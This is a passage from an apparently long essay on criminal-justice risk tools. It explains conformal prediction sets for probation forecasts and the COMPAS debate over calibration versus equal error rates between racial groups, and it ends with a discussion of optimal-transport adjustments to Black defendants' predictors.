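| Outcome | Probability | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No arrest | 0.43 | 0.43 + 0.35 + 0.22 | 1 |
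| Nonviolent arrest | 0.35 | 0.35 + 0.22 | 0.57 |
| Violent arrest | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.22 |

One way to understand the score is to start with all three outcomes in the set and remove them one by one, from least to most likely. Removing "violent arrest" lowers the set's probability by 0.22. Removing "nonviolent arrest" as well brings the total reduction to 0.57, and removing the last outcome brings it to 1. The most likely outcome always has a score of 1 because it is removed last.

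The builders know the outcomes of past cases, so they can look up the score of the true outcome in each one. One person in the data had a 0.54 probability of a nonviolent arrest, 0.27 of no arrest and 0.19 of a violent arrest, and then had no arrest. The score for that case is 0.27 + 0.19, or 0.46. Low scores come from cases with outcomes to which the model gave a low probability.

Kuchibhotla and Berk then found the cut-off that 70 percent of the past scores reach, with a tiny adjustment for the number of cases. In the probation data it was 0.6. For a new person, the prediction set lists every outcome with a score of at least 0.6. Since the second most likely outcome's score is 1 minus the probability of the most likely one, the rule at this level is simple. The set names one outcome if its probability is above 40 percent, and otherwise names two. For 95 percent coverage the cut-off falls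 to 0.26, and the sets grow. These four people come from the test half:

| Probability of no arrest, nonviolent arrest, violent arrest | Set at 70 percent | Set at 95 percent |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60, 0.24, 0.15 | No arrest | No arrest, nonviolent |
| 0.19, 0.24, 0.56 | Violent | Violent, nonviolent |
| 0.34, 0.27, 0.38 | Violent, no arrest | All three |
| 0.30, 0.35, 0.34 | Nonviolent, violent | All three |

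The choice between 70 and 95 percent is another value judgement, which Kuchibhotla and Berk leave to stakeholders. Officials who need clear forecasts may accept more sets that omit the true outcome. Those who are uncomfortable with a 30 percent chance of error have to work with larger sets, and a set that includes all three outcomes doesn't help them make a decision.

### Exchangeability

A department can use past cases to guarantee the reliability of a prediction about a new one only if the cases are exchangeable, meaning that they were equally likely to arrive in any order. Suppose the department has the scores of nine past cases and is about to learn the score of a tenth. If the ten cases are exchangeable, the tenth score has a one in ten chance of being the lowest. A cut-off set at the lowest of the nine past scores will therefore include the new person's true outcome about 90 percent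 of the time.

This argument does not depend on how the model works. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2026) explain in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* that the average guarantee holds even if the model fits the data extremely badly, though the prediction sets will then be large. The guarantee also averages over all the collections of past cases that a department might have drawn, but a real department has only one. Duchi shows in *Sample-Conditional Coverage in Conformal Prediction* that coverage is very likely to be near the target for the particular collection a department has. With 51,277 past cases, a department should expect to miss the target by no more than a few tenths of a percentage point.

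Kuchibhotla and Berk argue that the probation cases are exchangeable because courts try them one at a time before many different judges, so one person's sentence does not affect another's. They add that no major change in law or procedure altered the mix of offenders in those years. Splitting the data at random keeps the two halves exchangeable.

It is less certain that future probationers will be exchangeable with past ones. The National Institute of Justice, the US Justice Department's research agency, reported in 2013 that Philadelphia had been using its tool for four years, so forecasts were already influencing supervision while the department recorded the conduct in the data. A new tool would assign different people to close supervision, and if supervision affects arrests, the old cut-off may no longer fit. Even without such a change in policy, the Illinois parole table of 1938 overstated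 risk within a few years. The guarantee also covers only the kind of people judges put on probation, so a judge could not rely on it when deciding whether to send someone to prison.

### How the average can fail a sub-group

Even when its assumptions hold, an average guarantee can leave some sub-groups with very unreliable forecasts. For the person with probabilities of 0.43, 0.35 and 0.22, the set contains only "no arrest", because "nonviolent arrest" scores 0.57, below the cut-off of 0.6. If the probabilities are true, this set is right for just 43 of every 100 people in the sub-group, although the stated coverage is 70 percent. Adding "nonviolent arrest" would make it right for 78. The average guarantee still holds because sets for other sub-groups are right more than 70 percent of the time.

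More data and a better model would not necessarily solve the problem. Suppose that half of all probationers have these probabilities and that the other half have a 98 percent chance of no arrest and a 1 percent chance of each kind of arrest. Suppose also that the model estimates all of this perfectly. A tool that forecasts "no arrest" for everyone is right for 43 percent of the first half and 98 percent of the second, an average of 70.5 percent. This result passes the calibration step, which checks only the average.

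This casts some doubt on Kuchibhotla and Berk's claim that their approach can satisfy the sub-group guarantee when there are enough cases. The claim is more plausible for a numerical outcome, such as the number of days until a new arrest, because the builder can trim the range of days until it has exactly 70 percent coverage in each sub-group. With only three outcomes, a set's coverage often has to be above or below 70 percent, as with the choice between 78 and 43 percent. If coverage is above 70 percent in every sub-group, the average is too, and calibration lowers it by removing outcomes that some sub-groups needed to reach 70 percent. A cut-off of 0.3 would give every sub-group at least 70 percent coverage if the model's probabilities were exactly right, but builders calibrate because they can't count on that.

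The probabilities in the probation study are not exact. The 5-to-1 weighting raised the model's estimates of violence and lowered its estimates of no arrest. Kuchibhotla and Berk's cut-offs and set sizes imply that four-fifths of the people forecast to have no arrest were given a probability of 55 percent or less for that outcome, yet 81 percent of the whole group had no arrest. The true figure for the worked case is therefore probably higher than 43 percent.

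Coverage also fell below the target for the 8,914 people with a forecast of violence, and this failure does not depend on these estimates. Of this group, 31 percent had an arrest for violence, and the method added a second outcome to the sets of 37.6 percent. Even if every one of those second outcomes had come true, coverage would have been 68.5 percent. It was probably much lower. Across the whole test half, the second outcome came true in about a third of the cases where the method added one, and at that rate coverage for this group would be about 43 percent.

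### Calibrating each forecast separately

Kuchibhotla and Berk's remedy is what they call localised conformal prediction. They divide the calibration cases by the model's most likely outcome and repeat the procedure within each of the three groups. A new person with a forecast of violence then gets a cut-off based only on past people with a forecast of violence. (Angelopoulos and colleagues use the same name for a different method, which gives past cases different weights.)

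At the 70 percent level, the three cut-offs are 0.99 for a forecast of no arrest, 0.58 for a forecast of nonviolent arrest and 0.32 for a forecast of violent arrest. The table shows how many outcomes the sets contain under the original method, which uses one cut-off for everybody, and under the localised version.

| Most likely outcome | One cut-off: one outcome | One cut-off: two | Localised: one outcome | Localised: two | Localised: three |
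|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No arrest | 83.5% | 16.5% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Nonviolent arrest | 72.0% | 28.0% | 50.8% | 49.2% | 0% |
| Violent arrest | 62.4% | 37.6% | 0% | 98.2% | 1.8% |

Under the localised method, people with a forecast of violence almost never get a set containing only "violent". The person in the earlier table with a 56 percent probability of a violent arrest had the set "violent" under the original method and now has "violent, nonviolent". This seems a fairer account of the evidence, given that 69 percent of the forecasts of violence were wrong. At the 95 percent level, 72.6 percent of people with a forecast of violence get all three outcomes. Kuchibhotla and Berk again attribute much of this to the weighting of errors.

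Longer lists do not make the forecast of violence more accurate. Wheeler (2024), in *conformal sets and setting recall*, points out that conformal sets let a user control how often people with a given outcome have it in their set, but not how often a forecast of that outcome comes true. Localised calibration reaches 70 percent coverage for people with a forecast of violence by listing other outcomes as well, but the share of them for whom "violent arrest" is correct stays at 31 percent.

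The localised version guarantees coverage of at least 70 percent within each of the three forecast groups, as long as the cases are exchangeable. This improves on a single average, but three groups are far fewer than the possible combinations of 17 predictors. The person with probabilities of 0.43, 0.35 and 0.22 still gets "no arrest" as the only forecast, because forecasting only "no arrest" is correct for 81 percent of the group as a whole.

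Some people may be worse off under the localised method. Under the original method, 16.5 percent of the people with a forecast of no arrest had a second outcome in their sets, because the model gave no arrest a probability of less than about 40 percent. The localised method removes the second outcome for all of them, because the group is already above its target without it. The forecast group gets a stronger guarantee, but the people in it whose forecasts were least certain get more confident ones.

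A department could go further and calibrate separately for groups that it defines in advance, such as men under 30 with five or more prior arrests. This method, called Mondrian conformal prediction, gives each group its own guarantee, but Cresswell, Kumar and colleagues (2024) note in *Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact* that the results become erratic when groups are small. With fewer than 19 past cases in a group, the method can guarantee 95 percent coverage only by listing every possible outcome. Many exact combinations of 17 predictors will not have 19 past cases, even among 102,555 people.

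### What to do with two outcomes

A probation department must choose a level of supervision for each person, but a forecast of "violent or no arrest" is not enough to determine that level. *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction* (2025) recommends a cautious rule. For each available action, the official finds the worst result that could occur under any of the outcomes listed in the forecast, then chooses the action whose worst result is least bad. Suppose a department assigns the following harm scores, which are invented for illustration and include the burden of supervision on the offender.

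| | No arrest | Nonviolent arrest | Violent arrest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light supervision | 0 | 2 | 10 |
| Close supervision | 3 | 3 | 6 |

If the set is "no arrest, nonviolent", the worst result is 2 under light supervision and 3 under close supervision, so the department chooses light supervision. If the set includes "violent", the worst result is 10 under light supervision and 6 under close supervision, so the department chooses close supervision.

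With these numbers, the longer sets would not help people with a forecast of violence. Their sets all still include "violent", so the department would supervise all 8,914 of them closely, as it would have with the single forecast. Someone whose most likely outcome is no arrest could be worse off, because a set that included "violent" as a second possibility would put them under close supervision. The rule ignores how likely each listed outcome is, which may suit a decision with one catastrophic result but is hard on people supervised closely because of a remote chance of violence.

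The rule also assumes that one of the listed outcomes will occur, but the sets omit the true outcome for up to 30 percent of people. *Optimal Decision-Making Based on Prediction Sets* (2026) accounts for this by minimising the highest expected loss that the coverage allows. For a group whose sets have 70 percent coverage, the worst case is a 70 percent chance of the most harmful listed outcome and a 30 percent chance of the most harmful outcome of all. If the set is "no arrest, nonviolent", the expected harm is 0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × 10, or 4.4, under light supervision and 0.7 × 3 + 0.3 × 6, or 3.9, under close supervision, so the department should now choose close supervision. If the same set had 95 percent coverage, the figures would be 2.4 and 3.15, and light supervision would be better again.

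Perhaps the best practical argument for a sub-group guarantee is that the decision depends on the coverage figure, so the figure has to be right for the people the official applies it to. An average of 70 percent over the whole caseload does not justify using 70 percent for men aged 26 with five prior arrests, for whom the real figure might be 43 percent.

For the set "no arrest, nonviolent", a department can consider trial evidence as well as worst cases. The people in the Philadelphia trial were forecast to commit no serious crime, though they might commit lesser ones, and light supervision produced no detectable rise in their arrests. According to the National Institute of Justice, the Philadelphia department later assigned people forecast to commit no new offence, or only minor ones, to a unit with reduced supervision. Light supervision seems reasonable for people with this set unless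 they are much riskier than the people in the trial. There is no comparable evidence for sets that include violence.

The department could also treat a two-outcome forecast as a reason to find out more. Kuchibhotla and Berk compare it to a hurricane forecast that includes both landfall and no landfall, which makes other information more important. An officer might ask about a job or a drug treatment programme that is not in the administrative files. But this returns the decision to individual officers, who may respond differently to the same set. To keep the consistency of a formula, the department would need a written policy for each of the seven possible sets, including what further information could change the decision.

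People also make better use of short lists than of long ones. Cresswell and colleagues asked each of 600 paid participants to name a person's occupation from a photograph, name it from a short biography, or identify the emotion in a recorded voice. Each participant answered 50 questions, either unaided or with prediction sets that aimed at 90 percent coverage. Some sets met this target only on average, while others met it separately for each age group or sex.

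The sets usually helped, but in all three tasks the benefit differed more between groups when coverage was equal across groups than when it was only an average over everyone. In the photograph task, sets with equal coverage raised the odds of a correct answer by 37 percent for pictures of younger people and lowered them by 9 percent for pictures of older people, although the drop could be due to chance. Older people were harder for the model to classify, so their sets had to list more occupations to reach the same coverage, and the longer lists were less useful. Cresswell and colleagues recommend aiming for sets of equal size instead.

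The same trade-off exists in the probation data, where localised calibration gives the largest sets to people forecast to commit violence. The comparison with the experiments is loose, because participants had to choose one correct label and learned the answer immediately, whereas a probation officer chooses a level of supervision and may wait two years to learn the outcome. Equal set sizes would also be a doubtful goal for probation, because they would restore the confident forecasts of violence that are usually wrong. But the experiments are a reason not to assume that equally reliable sets will lead to equally good decisions.

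Even a perfect sub-group guarantee would not account for differences that the predictors do not record. Race is not among Kuchibhotla and Berk's 17 predictors, though they address it in separate work that also uses conformal sets. Black and White men aged 26 with five prior arrests therefore belong to the same sub-group. If there were equal numbers of each, the sets could be right for 60 percent of the Black men and 80 percent of the White men and still meet the 70 percent guarantee for the sub-group.

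## The case for equal error rates between racial groups

A tool that does not use race as an input can still make more mistakes about one race than another, and the difference shows only when errors are counted separately for each race. The best-known such count concerns COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions), which Northpointe, now Equivant, sold to jurisdictions across the United States. COMPAS scores people from 1 to 10 using their criminal records and a questionnaire that does not ask about race. Its critics and defenders agreed on most of the figures but disagreed about whether equal treatment means forecasts that are equally reliable for Black and White defendants or mistakes that are equally frequent for both.

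### ProPublica's figures

*Machine Bias* (Angwin, Larson and colleagues, 2016), published by ProPublica, reported that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants in Broward County, Florida, which used the scores in pretrial release decisions. The article opens with two petty thefts. A Black woman of 18 with four juvenile misdemeanours on her record had taken a child's bicycle and scooter, and COMPAS gave her an 8. A White man of 41 who had served five years for armed robbery and attempted armed robbery had shoplifted tools of about the same value, and he received a 3. Two years later she had no new charges, and he was in prison for a warehouse burglary. This comparison cannot show that race made the difference, because the two also differed in age, which had a large effect on COMPAS scores.

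The statistics are better evidence. For *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, ProPublica obtained the scores of all 18,610 people assessed in the county in 2013 and 2014 and kept those assessed before trial. It matched names and birth dates to court records and looked for a new offence within two years that led to a jail booking, excluding traffic tickets. It treated any score of 5 or more, which COMPAS labels medium or high, as a forecast of a new arrest. The table gives the results for 6,150 Black and White defendants.

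| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Rated higher risk, new arrest | 1,369 | 505 |
| Rated higher risk, no new arrest | 805 | 349 |
| Rated low risk, new arrest | 532 | 461 |
| Rated low risk, no new arrest | 990 | 1,139 |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |
| Forecasting error, higher-risk ratings | 37% | 41% |

Among people with no new arrest, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as White defendants to have a higher-risk rating. Among people with a new arrest, White defendants were much more likely than Black defendants to have a low-risk rating. The gap remained when ProPublica raised the threshold for higher risk to a score of 8, with false positive rates of 16 percent for Black defendants and 5 percent for White defendants.

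*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that ProPublica had mistakenly kept too many people with new arrests in this data, which raised the overall rearrest rate from 36 to 45 percent. The mistake has little effect on the false positive and false negative rates, because each is calculated only among people with the same outcome. But it inflates the base rates and makes the higher-risk ratings look more reliable than they were.

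### Northpointe's reply

Northpointe answered that a score meant about the same thing for both races. Among defendants rated higher-risk, 63 percent of Black defendants and 59 percent of White defendants reoffended. The rates were even closer at some individual scores. *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* (Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues, 2017) found that, among defendants with a score of 7, 61 percent of Black defendants and 60 percent of White defendants had a new arrest. Northpointe described the unequal errors as "a natural consequence of using unbiased scoring rules" for groups with different distributions of scores. It added that these error rates were of no practical use to the staff of criminal justice agencies.

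In a rejoinder, ProPublica accepted that Black defendants were more likely to be arrested again but replied that the errors look different to someone whom the tool has wrongly classed as a future criminal. It quoted the statistician Andrew Gelman, who said that such a system might be unbiased from the sentencer's perspective and biased from the defendant's. The two perspectives are easy to mix up, and ProPublica did so when it wrote that COMPAS had misclassified 45 percent of the Black defendants it rated higher risk. The correct figure was 37 percent, compared with 41 percent for White defendants. The 45 percent is the share of Black defendants with no new arrest whom COMPAS had rated higher risk.

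### What people who will not reoffend have in common

Supporters of equal error rates compare people by what they go on to do. If a court detains people to prevent future crimes, then two people who will not commit any are alike in the respect that matters, and race should not affect their chance of being wrongly labelled high risk. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) explain in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* that when people in one group who will not reoffend receive higher scores than their counterparts in another, they "have done nothing to warrant these higher scores". The law professor Danielle Citron connected the point to due process, which exists to protect people from false accusation.

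Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, calculated how such a gap could affect punishment. Suppose everyone labelled high-risk gets the maximum penalty for an offence and everyone else gets the minimum. Among people who do not reoffend, the average penalties of the two races then differ by the difference between maximum and minimum, multiplied by the difference in false positive rates. If the maximum were a year longer than the minimum, then at the Broward rates, Black defendants who did not reoffend would get sentences about two and a half months longer, on average, than white defendants who did not reoffend.

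Longer criminal records explain only part of the disparity. Among Broward defendants with no new arrest, the odds of a high-risk label were 2.6 times as high for Black as for White defendants. After Chouldechova adjusted for age, sex, number of prior offences and seriousness of the charge, the odds were still 1.7 times as high. Humerick proposes that sentencing tools aim for equal error rates, on the model of affirmative action in university admissions.

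One difficulty is that nobody at a bail hearing can tell who will reoffend, so a judge cannot use that to decide which defendants to treat alike. But a legislature can see from past cases that a tool will wrongly burden one race more often, even without knowing which defendants will reoffend, and it can reasonably ask whether the tool's benefits justify that.

### Why unequal base rates lead to unequal errors

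Chouldechova showed that a simple equation connects the two sets of figures, so the conflict between them was not a coincidence. In a group of *N* people with base rate *p*, *pN* have a new arrest and (1 − *p*)*N* do not. FPR and FNR are the false positive and false negative rates. The tool correctly labels a share 1 − FNR of the people with a new arrest as high risk, or *pN*(1 − FNR) people.

The positive predictive value, or PPV, is the share of high-risk labels that prove right. It equals one minus the forecasting error for those labels. For each correct label there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones, so multiplying this by the number of correct labels gives the number of false positives. Dividing the result by the (1 − *p*)*N* people with no new arrest gives the false positive rate:

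FPR = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

The Broward figures fit as follows.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate, *p* | 51% | 39% |
| *p*/(1 − *p*) | 1.06 | 0.65 |
| (1 − PPV)/PPV | 0.59 | 0.69 |
| 1 − FNR | 0.72 | 0.52 |
| FPR (product of the three rows above) | 0.45 | 0.23 |

If COMPAS had been equally reliable for both races and had missed the same share of future arrests in each, the last two factors would be the same for both, but the first would still be 1.06 for Black defendants and 0.65 for White defendants. The false positive rate for Black defendants would be about 1.6 times as high. In a group with a higher rate of new arrests, a larger share of people receive high-risk labels, and a fixed share of those labels are wrong. The false positive rate divides those mistakes by the number of people without a new arrest, who make up a smaller share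 of the group.

A developer can still choose which quantity to leave unequal. It could keep high-risk labels equally reliable and lower the false positive rate for Black defendants to the rate for White defendants. Chouldechova found that in Broward this would raise the false negative rate for Black defendants from 28 percent to about 70 percent, so the tool would label most Black defendants who reoffend as low-risk. Equalising the false negative rates instead would leave the false positive rates unequal.

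Chouldechova thinks it may sometimes be better to equalise false positive and false negative rates and let reliability differ. For example, COMPAS could have had a false positive rate of 32 percent and a false negative rate of 37 percent for both races, the rates ProPublica found for all defendants combined. Given the base rates of reoffending in Broward, 67 percent of Black defendants rated higher-risk would then have reoffended, but only 56 percent of White defendants with that rating. White defendants could complain that the same rating was weaker evidence against them.

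### The theorem for risk scores

Chouldechova's equation applies to tools that sort people into two categories. Kleinberg and colleagues proved a similar result for tools that give probabilities. They required calibration within each group and equal average scores across groups, both among people who have the outcome and, separately, among people who do not. A tool can meet all these conditions only if it predicts perfectly or the groups have equal base rates.

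The reason takes a few lines of algebra. In a calibrated group, the average score equals the base rate *p*. Let *x* be the average score of people who have the outcome and *y* the average score of those who do not. Then *px* + (1 − *p*)*y* = *p*, which rearranges to

*y* = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − *x*)

If Black and White defendants in Broward who were rearrested both had an average score of 60 percent, calibration would require the average among those not rearrested to be 42 percent for Black defendants and 26 percent for White defendants. When base rates differ, a calibrated tool can give both groups the same averages only if it predicts perfectly, scoring everyone who is rearrested at 100 percent and everyone else at 0. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that a tool can come close to meeting all the conditions only if it predicts almost perfectly or the groups have almost equal base rates.

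The theorem does not establish which condition matters most, and Kleinberg and colleagues decline to recommend one. Nor is it a reason to prefer judges to tools, because it applies to any method of assigning risk scores, including a judge's private estimates. It is not a defence of COMPAS either, because although any imperfect forecast produces some disparity when base rates differ, a county can choose not to base detention on forecasts. Corbett-Davies and colleagues mention replacing pretrial detention with supervision outside jail as an option.

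To avoid the conflict between calibration and equal error rates, Nielsen and Stewart (2024), in *New Possibilities for Fair Algorithms*, propose spanning, a weaker condition related to calibration. Spanning can hold alongside equal error rates even when base rates differ and prediction is imperfect. Developers may find this useful, but someone still has to argue that the weaker condition is all that fairness requires.

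### Different thresholds for the same risk

Equal error rates also conflict with the idea that people with the same risk should get the same decision. If a court applied one threshold to all defendants in Broward, Black defendants would have a higher false positive rate than White defendants. To close the gap, the court would have to raise the threshold for Black defendants or lower it for White defendants. Corbett-Davies and colleagues proved that if false positive rates must be equal and the number of detentions is fixed, the rule that prevents the most violent crime generally sets a separate threshold for each race. For example, a court might detain White defendants whose risk of violence is at least 10 percent, but Black defendants only if their risk is at least 20 percent. It would then detain a White defendant with a 15 percent risk and release a Black defendant with the same risk.

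To estimate the tradeoff, the researchers trained their own model on 3,377 Broward defendants to predict an arrest for violence within two years. They then compared rules that would each detain 30 percent of defendants.

| Rule | Detainees whom a single threshold would release | Estimated rise in violent crime by released defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Equal false positive rates | 14% | 7% |
| Equal detention rates | 17% | 9% |
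| Equal detention rates among people with similar numbers of prior convictions | 10% | 4% |

Corbett-Davies and colleagues also report a drawback of the single threshold. It would have detained 40 percent of Black defendants and 18 percent of White defendants. Among defendants who were not arrested for violence in the following two years, it would have detained 32 percent of Black defendants and 14 percent of White defendants.

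Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026), in *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, argue that this kind of estimate exaggerates the downside of fairness because it measures accuracy against racially biased arrest records. The objection is a reason to treat the 7 percent as uncertain, but it does not remove the conflict. Even with perfect records, equal false positive rates would usually require different thresholds for groups with different patterns of risk.

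The false positive rate also depends on who else is in the group. Suppose the Broward police had arrested about 1,640 more Black people, all rated low risk by COMPAS and none arrested again later. The false positive rate for Black defendants would have fallen from 45 to 23 percent, the same as for White defendants. Yet COMPAS would still have wrongly rated the same 805 people higher risk, and the police would have needlessly arrested many others. Sharad Goel, who co-wrote the Broward cost estimates, warned in the abstract of his talk *Measuring Fraud and Fairness* that requiring equal error rates can harm the groups it is meant to protect.

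### Coins and rooms

The philosopher Brian Hedden goes further in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* (2021), arguing that unequal error rates need not be unfair, even when base rates are equal. In his central example, each person receives a random coin labeled with its true chance of landing heads, then goes at random to one of two rooms. A predictor reads each label and forecasts heads if the chance is above 50 percent.

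| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Coins | 12 with a 75% chance of heads, 8 with 12.5% | 10 with a 60% chance of heads, 10 with 40% |
| Coins that land heads | 10 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| False positive rate | 30% | 40% |
| False negative rate | 10% | 40% |
| Forecasts of heads that prove right | 75% | 60% |

Nobody has treated the people in Room B unfairly. Their coins' chances of landing heads are closer to 50 percent, so their flips are harder to predict. Hedden considers eleven statistical measures of fairness, and this predictor violates all of them except calibration within each room. He concludes that none of the other ten is necessary for fairness.

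In *Fairness in machine learning* (2020), the philosopher Robert Long gives a positive reason to keep calibration. He imagines that a score of 8 means an 80 percent chance of rearrest for White defendants but only 60 percent for Black defendants. A judge who did not know this and detained everyone with an 8 would hold Black defendants on weaker evidence, with the same effect as openly setting a lower threshold for them.

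Hedden's example shows that unequal error rates can be innocent, but a small change makes it less reassuring. Suppose each room has 100 people and the same set of coins, 60 with a 75 percent chance of heads and 40 with a 12.5 percent chance. Someone carelessly labels Room B's coins in two batches of 50, giving every coin its batch's average. One batch has 38 of the stronger coins and 12 of the weaker ones, so its coins are labeled 60 percent, and the coins in the other batch are labeled 40 percent. The expected percentages in the table stay the same, and the labels are still calibrated in both rooms. But the people in Room B now have a good complaint, because someone could have forecast their coins as accurately as Room A's and did not take the trouble.

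Corbett-Davies and colleagues describe how an official could do this deliberately. The official sorts Black defendants into risk levels of 10, 20 and 40 percent, but gives every White defendant the White average of 20 percent. The official then jails everyone who scores above 30 percent, which includes some Black defendants but no White ones, even though the scores are calibrated for both races.

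Checking calibration therefore cannot distinguish an honest tool from a careless or rigged one. Unequal error rates are at least a reason to look at how the tool works, and Hedden accepts that they can be evidence of unfairness. According to a reply to Hedden, summarised by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, the coin argument does not apply to most automated decision systems in use. Risk assessment tools do seem closer to the careless labels than to the accurate ones. A 60 percent risk of arrest is an average over people with similar records, and better information might separate those likely to be arrested from the rest.

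The law professor Deborah Hellman also treats error rates as evidence. In *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness*, Hellman (2020) argues that equal reliability concerns what an official should believe about a person with a given score, while fairness usually concerns what the official does. She recommends comparing the ratio of false positives to false negatives. In Broward there were 151 false positives for every 100 false negatives among Black defendants, and 76 for every 100 among White defendants. Such a gap might mean that somebody considers a needless detention less serious when the defendant is Black. It might also have an innocent cause, since in Hedden's coin example the ratio is 3 to 1 in Room A and 1 to 1 in Room B, even though both rooms have the same threshold. Hellman claims only that a difference in ratios gives reason to suspect unfairness, and Hedden's example does not refute that.

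Calibration has its own critics. In *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias*, Lippert-Rasmussen points out that people do not usually consider hiring unfairly biased just because it lacks calibration, and doubts that algorithms should be judged differently.

### Whether the wrongly labelled have a complaint about race

A Black defendant with a false high-risk label can complain about the mistake. Long denies that unequal false positive rates add a complaint about race, and gives the example of a teacher who grades papers from two classes. In the first class, 20 papers deserve an A and 10 deserve a B, and in the second the numbers are reversed. The teacher gives 10 Bs in the first class, two of them wrongly, and 20 in the second, four of them wrongly, so four out of five Bs are correct in each class. But 10 percent of the papers that deserve an A in the first class get a B, compared with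 40 percent in the second. A student in the second class with an undeserved B would have received the same grade for the same paper in the first.

Long also considers a government that gives people at high risk of rearrest money instead of jailing them. With Broward's base rates, equal false positive rates would require a higher risk threshold for Black people than for White people, which would make the payment harder for Black people to get. This counts heavily against the idea that equal error rates are valuable in themselves.

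Long accepts different thresholds when mistakes harm one group more than another, and thinks there are many reasons to believe that pretrial detention is worse for Black defendants and their communities. But the adjustment to the thresholds should then reflect the extra harm, and it would equalise false positive rates only by coincidence.

The grading example depends on the paper staying the same when the student changes class. But race, as Hedden acknowledges, influences the features that people have. Because of how the police choose whom to stop, a Black defendant with four prior arrests might have had only two if White. That defendant has a complaint about race even if the tool treats every record the same way. Equalizing error rates would be a crude remedy, because it would raise the threshold for every Black defendant by an amount that depends on the spread of risk in each group rather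 than on how much race has distorted anyone's record.

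## The case for forecasting Black offenders as if they were White

If unequal policing has lengthened Black defendants' records, a developer could try to correct the records before the tool uses them. Berk and colleagues propose replacing each Black defendant's predictor values with those of a White counterpart, then forecasting as if the person were White.

Berk and colleagues' premise is that Black and White defendants, as classes, are not similarly situated. In their data, Black defendants are somewhat younger, faced their first adult charge earlier and have more prior arrests for violence. A tool that uses these facts will forecast violence for a larger share of Black defendants than of White defendants. Sentencing law compares people by crime and criminal record, but that comparison cannot settle whether this is unfair if race has affected the record. Berk and colleagues take no position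 on how much of the difference comes from police bias. They start from the common view that White defendants have an advantage, and they want the tool to extend it to Black defendants.

Berk and colleagues also argue that fairness needs a stated baseline. A county could equalise its forecasts by treating White defendants as it now treats Black defendants, by doing the reverse, or by compromising between the two. It could even make both groups equally worse off. They use as their baseline the tool that a jurisdiction would normally use for White defendants, even if that tool has defects.

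### Training only on White cases

The first step is to train the model on White defendants alone. Their arrest records are less likely to reflect excessive policing, and the model cannot learn to distinguish between races when its training data include only one.

Leaving race out of the predictors does not have the same effect as training the model only on White offenders. *Equal Protection Under Algorithms* (Yang and Dobbie, 2020) shows this with an invented population of 100 people, half of them Black. Among people of the same race, a criminal record raises the chance of missing court by 54 percentage points, but a model without race estimates the increase at 71 points. Black people in the example more often have a record and also miss court more often for other reasons, so the model attributes part of the racial difference to the record. This cannot happen if everyone in the training data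 is White.

In *Almost Politically Acceptable Criminal Justice Risk Assessment*, Berk and Elzarka (2019) tested training a model only on White defendants, using data from 300,000 arraignments, the hearings soon after arrest at which a magistrate decides whether to release a defendant. They wanted a tool that enough of the people involved could accept, whether or not claims of racial bias were true. The White-trained model forecast a violent arrest for 9 percent of White defendants and 16 percent of Black defendants. A model trained on both races forecast one for 12 percent of each group, which would mean that White-only training created the gap. But that comparison is doubtful because the records may not have been sorted correctly by race. The table behind it implies that 10 percent of White defendants had a violent arrest, while the paper elsewhere gives 7 percent.

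Berk and Elzarka then tried to narrow the gap by discounting Black defendants' prior arrests. Replacing each count with its square root raised forecasts of violence to 21 percent, probably because the model had been trained on ordinary counts. Retraining the model to give less weight to violent arrests worked better, lowering the forecasts to 3 percent for White defendants and 5 percent for Black defendants. This narrowed the gap in percentage points, but the counts in their tables show that the ratio of the Black rate to the White rate rose from 1.6 to 2. The new model also missed 91 percent of the Black defendants who were later arrested for a violent crime, up from 72 percent.

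In *Improving Fairness in Criminal Justice Algorithmic Risk Assessments Using Conformal Prediction Sets*, Berk and Kuchibhotla (2021) gave more weight to Black defendants who resembled White defendants when they tallied the results. This lowered the share of Black defendants with a forecast of violence from 41 to 29 percent, about the same as for White defendants. But the weights changed only the summary table and not any individual's forecast, so Berk and Kuchibhotla call the weighting a diagnostic procedure, not a remedy.

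### Transporting the predictors

Optimal transport changes the facts the model receives about each person. Berk and colleagues give the example of a Black defendant aged 18 who has three prior robbery arrests and was first arrested at 14. The method might give this person the values of a White defendant aged 20 who has one prior robbery arrest and was first arrested at 16. The White-trained model then uses those values to make its forecast.

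The method pairs the two populations so that the total change is as small as possible. Let *X* be a Black defendant's predictor values and *T*(*X*) the values that replace them. The optimal map *T* minimises the average squared distance

E‖*X* − *T*(*X*)‖²

among all maps that give Black defendants, as a group, the same distribution of predictor values as White defendants.

Suppose that prior arrests are the only predictor, that five Black defendants have 1, 2, 4, 6 and 9 of them, and that five White defendants have 0, 1, 2, 4 and 7. One map leaves the first three Black defendants unchanged, since each has an exact White match, and changes 6 to 0 and 9 to 7. Its squared distances total 36 + 4 = 40. Another map pairs the two groups in order, changing 1 to 0, 2 to 1, 4 to 2, 6 to 4 and 9 to 7. Its squared distances total 1 + 1 + 4 + 4 + 4 = 14, which makes it the optimal map. Because distances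 are squared, one large change adds more to the total than several small changes of the same combined size, so the optimal map changes each Black defendant's count by only one or two arrests.

With 21 predictors, there is no single order to follow, so Berk and colleagues use linear programming to find the best pairing. That pairing depends on the scale of each predictor, because the distance combines years of age with numbers of arrests. Someone must decide how many years count as much as one arrest. Dwork and colleagues faced the same difficulty in measuring how alike two people are.

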